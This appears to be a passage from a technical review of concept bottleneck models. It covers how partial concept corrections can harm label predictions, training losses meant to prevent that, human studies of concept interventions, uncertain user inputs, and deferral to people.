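The clinician was right about the fever, but the unnamed value still depends on the old fever prediction, so the correction reverses the model's sepsis prediction. If the model gets fever wrong in 1% of patients, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1.

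Both conditions nevertheless hold. The fever activation gives as much information about the score as true fever status does, so localisation is exact. Someone who knows the true fever status can tell from the unnamed value whether the patient has sepsis, except in the 1% of cases where the model was wrong, so sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 of a bit.

In this example, 1% of scores are wrong both before and after corrections. Only the size of the errors grows, and the proof makes the harm unlimited by giving sepsis more and more points. The result also contradicts Espinosa Zarlenga less than it may seem to, because the earlier paper already stated that benign leakage alone does not make a model correctable, and that the label predictor must also use the information properly.

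### How often do partial corrections do harm?

For their test on CUB, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the dataset's 312 attributes. For each set, they trained hybrids with 32 unnamed units on image features from CLIP. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders, using the labels for each photograph instead of the species-level labels.

Without *L*<sub>int</sub>, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). With *L*<sub>int</sub>, it lowered the loss by 0.0019 nats, but 91.2% of the sequences still passed through at least one state that was worse than making no correction.

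They therefore added a monotonic loss, which penalises every step that makes a prediction worse:

*L*<sub>mono</sub> = average of max(0, loss after correcting one more concept − loss before)

If the loss for one photograph goes from 0.70 to 0.75, 0.60 and then 0.62 as a user corrects three concepts, the penalties are 0.05, 0 and 0.02. *L*<sub>int</sub> would use only the final 0.62. Training computes *L*<sub>mono</sub> at a few randomly sampled steps and uses it to adjust the unnamed values and the label predictor, but not the concept predictions, which it might otherwise distort to reduce the penalty.

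| | *L*<sub>int</sub> only | *L*<sub>int</sub> and *L*<sub>mono</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences with a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest partial harm, in nats | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Label accuracy before corrections | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared error of concepts | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The model trained with neither loss had similar label accuracy, 77.9%, and a slightly lower concept error, 0.141.

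The 91.2% includes negligible harms, because Verghese and colleagues count a sequence as harmful if the average loss ever rises more than 0.00000001 nats above its starting value. The largest rise from correcting only some of the concepts, 0.0054 nats, would lower a typical probability for the right species only from 0.480 to 0.477. Correcting all 50 concepts also helped little, improving the loss by only 0.0019 nats. These models evidently get most of their information about the species from something other than the concepts. Some of the harm may also come from errors in the "true" values, which are crowdworkers' labels for single photographs.

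Verghese and colleagues also trained 10,500 models on artificial data with five named concepts, which let them test all 120 correction orders. Without either loss, 84% of the sequences were harmful. Giving the unlisted concepts more influence over the label increased full harm and the share of harmful sequences, but not the largest partial harm. On CUB, all three measures rose as the concept list became less complete.

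### Less harm or weaker corrections?

Harm depends on the starting loss as well as the loss after a correction, so a model can reduce it by starting with worse predictions. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, repeated the CUB experiment and found this effect. The monotonic loss again cut the share of harmful sequences, by 39.5 percentage points, but it also raised the average label loss in all 80 concept sets, whether they had corrected none, some or all of the concepts.

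Before any correction, the penalised models' loss was 0.0111 nats higher than that of models trained with *L*<sub>int</sub> alone. At the points of greatest harm, it was 0.0069 nats higher. Measured harm was therefore 0.0042 nats lower with the penalty, although the predictions were worse at both points. This is hard to see in label accuracy, which hardly changes when a model gives the right species a slightly lower probability.

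A model can also reduce harm by responding less to every correction. To test for this, Lai and colleagues fixed the starting predictions and trained only the weights that determine how corrections affect the label. With the monotonic penalty, single corrections did 8.5% as much harm as without it, but only 9.3% as much good. In a separate test, they shrank the response to corrections in models trained with *L*<sub>int</sub> alone to about 13% of its normal size. These models had the same largest partial harm as the penalised models and a lower loss at every stage.

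The penalty can weaken useful corrections because it applies to any rise in loss on an individual photograph, whereas a correction is harmful only if it raises the average loss. Suppose a bird has a 0.9 probability of being species A and a 0.1 probability of being species B, and 20% of A and 80% of B have long tails. On learning that the tail is long, a perfect predictor should lower the probability of A to 0.69. If the bird is an A, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.37. The penalty applies to that rise, even though learning about the tail lowers the loss on average. In the penalised models, 83% of the remaining penalty on training images came from steps that lowered the average loss.

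Lai and colleagues found a similar trade-off in CEMs for breast ultrasound. They compared training on the average loss over partly corrected states with training on the worst state. In all 21 comparisons, starting from the same uncorrected predictions, worst-case training reduced both the harm and the benefit of corrections, but it reduced the benefit more. On one set of images, harm fell by 0.039 nats and benefit by 0.073. These models predicted concepts poorly, so the balance might differ in models that predict them better.

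A designer should therefore compare models by their loss after partial corrections, not only by how much that loss has risen from its value before any correction. By that measure, the experiments confirm that partial corrections can still do harm under *L*<sub>int</sub>, but they do not show that *L*<sub>mono</sub> makes corrections more useful.

### Inputs the label predictor never saw

Suppose a knee's severity is the sum of its grades for bone spurs and for joint-space narrowing. A certain kind of x-ray clearly shows a total of 3 but not which sign is worse. Half of these knees have grades of 1 and 2, and the other half have 2 and 1:

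| | Spur | Narrowing | Predicted severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Spur corrected | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both corrected | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The model predicts the right label before any correction and after both, but the wrong label after only one. Training on all-predicted and all-true values would never have given the label predictor the mixed pair in the middle row. With 50 yes-or-no concepts, a user can correct about 10<sup>15</sup> different subsets for each photograph, but the ordinary label loss and *L*<sub>int</sub> cover only the cases where the user corrects none of the concepts or all of them.

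Verghese and colleagues give this as the main reason for partial harm. In a hybrid, a correction also breaks the learned relationship between the named concepts and the unnamed values, as in the sepsis example. Leakage makes the problem worse, but the knee model makes the mistake even without leakage.

An identity that Lai and colleagues use makes the cause more precise:

harm(*S*) = *K*<sub>after</sub> − *K*<sub>before</sub> − I(*Y*; *C*<sub>*S*</sub> | *X*)

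*K* measures how far the model's predictions are from the best possible ones given the same information. The last term is the value of the information the user provides, which is never negative. A correction therefore makes predictions worse on average only if it increases the label predictor's *K* by more than that value. An unfamiliar input can cause this by increasing *K*<sub>after</sub>.

If unfamiliar inputs are the cause, training on partly corrected states should help. Lai and colleagues added the ordinary label loss at those states, which lowered the loss after partial corrections by 0.0046 to 0.0072 nats but did not reduce measured harm.

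### What follows for each form

Verghese and colleagues tested only hybrids with real-valued concept scores. We mostly have to infer what their explanation implies for other forms of score, though some earlier results are relevant.

A joint soft CBM learns to predict labels from its own concept predictions, so its training data may rarely contain values of exactly 0 or 1, and even more rarely a mixture of corrected and uncorrected values. An independent model trains only on 0s and 1s, so each correction makes its input more like its training data. Correcting only some of the concepts should therefore do less harm in independent models, which fits the accuracy curves that Havasi and colleagues measured.

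Almudévar and colleagues' minimal CBMs also fit this explanation. They responded best to corrections when the penalty was weak or medium, even though the weak penalty had hardly reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, possibly because training pulls the activations towards the values that a user enters. Similarity scores can differ more from those values. Shi and colleagues warn that replacing all the scores with yes-or-no labels removes differences in strength and gives the classifier a very different kind of input.

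**Hard activations.** In a model that thresholds its concepts, corrected and uncorrected values are all 0 or 1, so only their combination can be unfamiliar to the label predictor. Suppose the label predictor counts how many concepts match each species, and every bird of a species has the same concept labels. Correcting a mistake adds one match for the true species, while each rival either gains or loses one, so the correction never lowers the true species' score relative to a rival's. This guarantee may not hold for a trained label predictor, which may weight the concepts differently. Nobody has yet measured partial harm in hard CBMs as Verghese and colleagues did for hybrids.

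A model that learns a joint distribution over concepts can update the uncorrected concepts after a correction. This should reduce partial harm, because it replaces an unlikely combination with a more plausible one. In the knee example, a joint model would raise the narrowing grade to 2 when given a spur grade of 1. If the learned distribution, the update and the label predictor were all exact, *K* would be zero before and after, and a correction could not do harm on average. Real models fall short of this, as shown by the early dips in accuracy that Park saw with a stochastic CBM.

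The experiments show partial harm in hybrids that keep their unnamed values fixed during a correction. Marcou and colleagues update those values together with the concepts and compute *L*<sub>int</sub> after the update. This should keep the values and concepts consistent, but their loss still covers only the case where every concept is correct.

The covariance determines whether such an update could repair the sepsis example. Fever and the unnamed value rise together in patients without sepsis and move in opposite directions in patients with it. These relationships cancel out across all patients, so a single covariance matrix would show no link. Marcou and colleagues predict a separate matrix for each input, which could in principle represent both relationships.

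CEM training already includes partial corrections, in the form of random interventions. Lai and colleagues compared an ordinary CEM on CUB with a version that had further training for corrections. The second model's share of harmful sequences was 12.6 percentage points lower, but its loss after partial corrections was 0.012 nats higher, almost entirely because its predictions were worse before any correction.

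## What do people gain from each form?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, a program corrected the model by copying annotated values. A person may not bother to check a concept, may misjudge it, or may be unsure about it. What people gain therefore depends on how the model displays its concepts and how it handles answers they are unsure of.

### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with people. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Each participant received one of four levels of support and classified ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly.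 The table shows the participants' accuracy.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |

Always accepting the model's label would have scored 80%. On emails, all three kinds of support helped, with no significant difference between them. On sparrows, only the two kinds with concepts were significantly better than no support, but neither was significantly better than the label alone.

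Participants mostly changed concepts that had been wrongly detected. On sparrows, they switched 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones, and on emails, 22% and 9%. But more than a third of those who could change concepts never did. Those who did so on sparrows reached 86% accuracy, significantly higher than people who saw only the label. They may have been more attentive, although excluding participants who never changed a concept made no comparable difference on emails.

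Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when people are unsure of the label and can easily check the concepts. A bird's striped chest, for example, is easier to verify than an email's "operational tone". When two of the researchers labelled the items separately, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts and 74% of the email concepts.

Participants saw a blue box for a detected concept and a grey one otherwise, but the label predictor received a graded score between −1 and 1. Two emails with the same blue boxes could therefore get different labels, and the instructions warned participants about this. Clicking a box moved its score to the opposite extreme, and a second click restored the original score. If "striped chest" had a score of 0.1, its box was blue, and a participant who plainly saw the stripes could leave the score at 0.1 or switch it to −1, but could not raise it to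 1. The studies therefore tested a soft CBM with a yes-or-no display, not a hard CBM.

### Sliders instead of switches

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave people a slider from 0 to 1 for each concept. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin images, and 104 other people played Blackjack while a model suggested moves. Seven of the 12 experts used the sliders, as did 23 of the 52 players who had them.

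The researchers counted a change as an error correction if the participant moved the slider once, to within 0.1 of either end. Only 83 of the players' 243 changes and 48 of the experts' 93 met this definition. The rest were intermediate values or repeated moves, which Furby and colleagues attribute partly to people exploring how the model responds. These changes are weak evidence that people want to express partial belief. Some Blackjack concepts, such as whether the dealer has several cards, have no sensible intermediate value, and Bogani and colleagues argue that the sliders may have confused participants.

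Adjusting the sliders usually made the concept values more accurate, but mostly did not improve the model's label. Players who used the sliders were not significantly more accurate than those who did not. Showing the concepts did help, since players who saw them without sliders did better than players who saw only the suggested move.

### Yes, 70% or 60–80%?

None of the studies reviewed here showed people the same predictions in different forms. The switches and sliders were tested with different tasks, models and participants, so their results don't show which display works better. The studies support showing people a few concepts they can check, but they don't establish whether to use yes-or-no values, percentages or intervals. A direct test would keep the predictions and the label fixed and randomly assign people to see "yes", "70%" or "60–80%".

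Chatterjee and colleagues ran a similar comparison on language models. They gave each model a list of a bird's attributes, with or without the annotator's marks of "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and asked it to choose the species from seven to nine options. The marks raised the macro F1 of three text-only models by 2.0 to 7.8 points. Two models that also received the photograph gained at most 2.1 points. The marks therefore contain useful information, but people might ignore or misread them.

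### Corrections that are right 80% of the time

*Measuring What Matters* uses a robot benchmark to vary how accurate the corrections are, which is hard to control with real people. The models classify cartoon robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" from body parts such as antennae and feet. The corrections come from a source that is always right, from a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time, or from a language model that is given a sharper image. A program selects the robots whose label is reasonably likely to change and corrects the concepts most likely to change it.

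The table shows accuracy with a well-chosen list of seven concepts. Each group of three figures gives accuracy after correcting up to one, up to three and all seven concepts. A standard network without concepts reached 88%.

| Model | No correction | Perfect source | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 84.5% | 91.8 / 91.8 / 92.0% | 88.6 / 86.6 / 86.0% | 83.9 / 83.5 / 83.6% |
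| Concept embedding (CEM) | 84.2% | 87.8 / 89.3 / 89.2% | 85.4 / 84.5 / 84.6% | 82.3 / 81.3 / 82.1% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 87.2 / 88.2 / 90.2% | 85.4 / 82.9 / 84.3% | 82.9 / 80.2 / 82.3% |
| Energy-based | 87.3% | 85.0 / 85.4 / 91.0% | 84.4 / 81.4 / 85.4% | 84.0 / 81.1 / 84.7% |

When the expert made the corrections, the ordinary CBM did best after one and got worse with more. This is probably because the model was already right about most of the other concepts more than 80% of the time, so the expert's answers replaced better ones. The ProbCBM and the energy-based model would have done better without the expert.

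The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, yet its corrections helped far less. Across this concept list and a less suitable one, the ordinary CBM recovered 42% of the possible gain with the expert and 11% with the language model. The language model could only guess whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Replacing its answers about knees with the expert's raised accuracy after one correction from 83.9% to 88.5%, and the reverse swap lowered accuracy with the expert from 88.6% to 84.0%. The best corrector is therefore someone who is good at the concepts the CBM gets wrong, which may not be clear from their average accuracy.

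Confirming a model's prediction can also lower its accuracy. In a further test, the program set each concept to the model's own prediction, rounded to yes or no. This had no effect on the ordinary CBM, whose label predictor works with yes-or-no values. On the affected robots, it lowered the CEM's accuracy by 16.4 percentage points and the ProbCBM's by 15.3, because a confirmation replaces the vector computed from the image even when the yes-or-no answer stays the same.

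How much corrections help also depends on the source of the concept labels. On photographs of skin lesions, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%, but the accuracy of a label-free CBM trained on CLIP's scores fell from 69.7% to 68.8%.

### A correction that changes almost nothing

A user's correct answer can also have too little effect. *Measuring What Matters* found that when a ProbCBM's detector cannot recognise a concept, the "present" and "absent" vectors used to correct that concept are nearly identical. The model learns these vectors by matching them to its concept detector, so training does not separate them if the image gives no clue to the concept. The label predictor then receives almost the same input whether the user answers yes or no.

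The effect was clearest when the label depended on only three concepts, two of which the detectors could only guess. Since 87.5% of the robots were Glorps, the ProbCBM predicted "Glorp" for every robot. With up to three perfect corrections, its accuracy was still 87.2%, while the ordinary CBM's rose from 83.9% to 96.6% and the CEM's from 86.4% to 93.3%. The ordinary CBM's label predictor is trained on true concept values, and the CEM is trained with corrections while it learns the label, so in both models marking a concept present or absent leads to different predictions. The ProbCBM's uncertainty may point a user to the right concept, but correcting it then hardly changes the prediction.

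### "Probably, 70%"

A user who cannot see a bird's wing clearly may want to answer "70% likely to be red". How the model handles that answer depends on the form of the activation.

| Form | What the model does with "70%" |
|---|---|
| Probability | Replaces its own probability with 0.7 |
| Logit | Needs a conversion; the inverse sigmoid gives 0.85 |
| Yes or no, by thresholding | Rounds it to "present", exactly as if the user were certain |
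| Yes or no, by averaging | Averages the predictions for "present" and "absent" with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Concept embedding | Mixes the "present" and "absent" vectors in the same proportions |
| Joint distribution | Can treat it as evidence about this concept and related ones |

Replacing the model's probability with the user's can lower it even when both think the concept is present. If the model gives "red wing" a probability of 0.9 and the user answers "70%", the probability falls to 0.7. Treating her answer as evidence would instead strengthen the prediction. If people who answer this way are right 70% of the time, the answer multiplies the odds by 7/3, which raises them from 9:1 to 21:1, a probability of 0.95. If the model had started at 0.2, the answer would raise the probability to 0.37.

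This calculation assumes that the user and the model make independent mistakes. If the same shadow misleads both, or if she based her 70% partly on the model's 0.9, the calculation counts some of the evidence twice.

In a joint model, a user's answer about one concept also changes the probabilities of other concepts. In the earlier example with two profiles, answering "present" with certainty raised the probability of the second concept from 0.50 to 0.625, and answering with 70% confidence would raise it to 0.55. Park's test with wrong answers showed that discounting them in this way helps.

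### What happens with real uncertainty?

Collins and colleagues describe their 2023 work as the first to study uncertain users of concept-based models. In simulations, uncertain answers sharply reduced the benefit of corrections in both soft CBMs and CEMs trained only on labels that expressed no uncertainty. Training on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in training did harm.

Using the annotators' marks in CUB requires someone to decide what number "probably" stands for, and different choices sometimes changed label accuracy dramatically. How the remaining doubt is spread also matters. Suppose a beak has nine possible shapes and the annotator is 70% sure it is "dagger". If the program gives each of the other eight shapes a probability of 0.3, the probabilities add up to 3.1, although the beak has only one shape. Spreading the doubt this broadly could make corrections much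 less useful.

Asking people for percentages avoids some of this guesswork, but in CUB-S, the dataset that Collins and colleagues collected, some answers corrected a wrong species prediction while others made a right one wrong. Training on uncertain labels only partly solved this problem. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. On average, participants understated small probabilities and overstated large ones, perhaps because they rounded to 0 or 100 to save effort. A model that takes "100%" literally would therefore give some answers too much weight. This measure of calibration is imperfect because it used species averages as the correct answers.

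### When is it worth asking?

A model can also learn when to rely on a person. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a "defer" option to the possible values of each concept and of the label. When the model chooses it, a person supplies the value. The training objective adds one point for each mistake, by the model or the person, plus a fixed penalty for each deferral. If the person is right 80% of the time and the penalty is 0.05, deferring adds 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 points on average, so the model should defer only when its own chance of error is above 25%.

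The model learns separately for each concept when to defer, so in the robot benchmark it could learn not to ask the language model about knees. It needs examples of the person's answers for training, and the penalty for deferring is hard to set. On synthetic data, the model left every label to the person when the penalty was below 0.05.

The Sudoku test in *Measuring What Matters* measures how much work it takes a person to check a model's concepts. The model decides whether a completed board is valid using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The target is 99% accuracy on the boards the model decides, and a person handles the rest. The work saved is the share of boards the model decides minus the average share of concepts the person checks.

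| Model | No checks | Up to three checks | All 27 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% |
| ProbCBM | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| Concept embedding (CEM) | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% |

These figures vary widely between runs, and only the CEM saved significantly more work with all 27 checks than with none. A person who has checked every row, column and block already knows whether the board is valid. Yet in the other three models, 38% to 49% of the boards left to a person remained undecided after all 27 checks, because the label predictor's output was still uncertain for boards that broke only a few rules.
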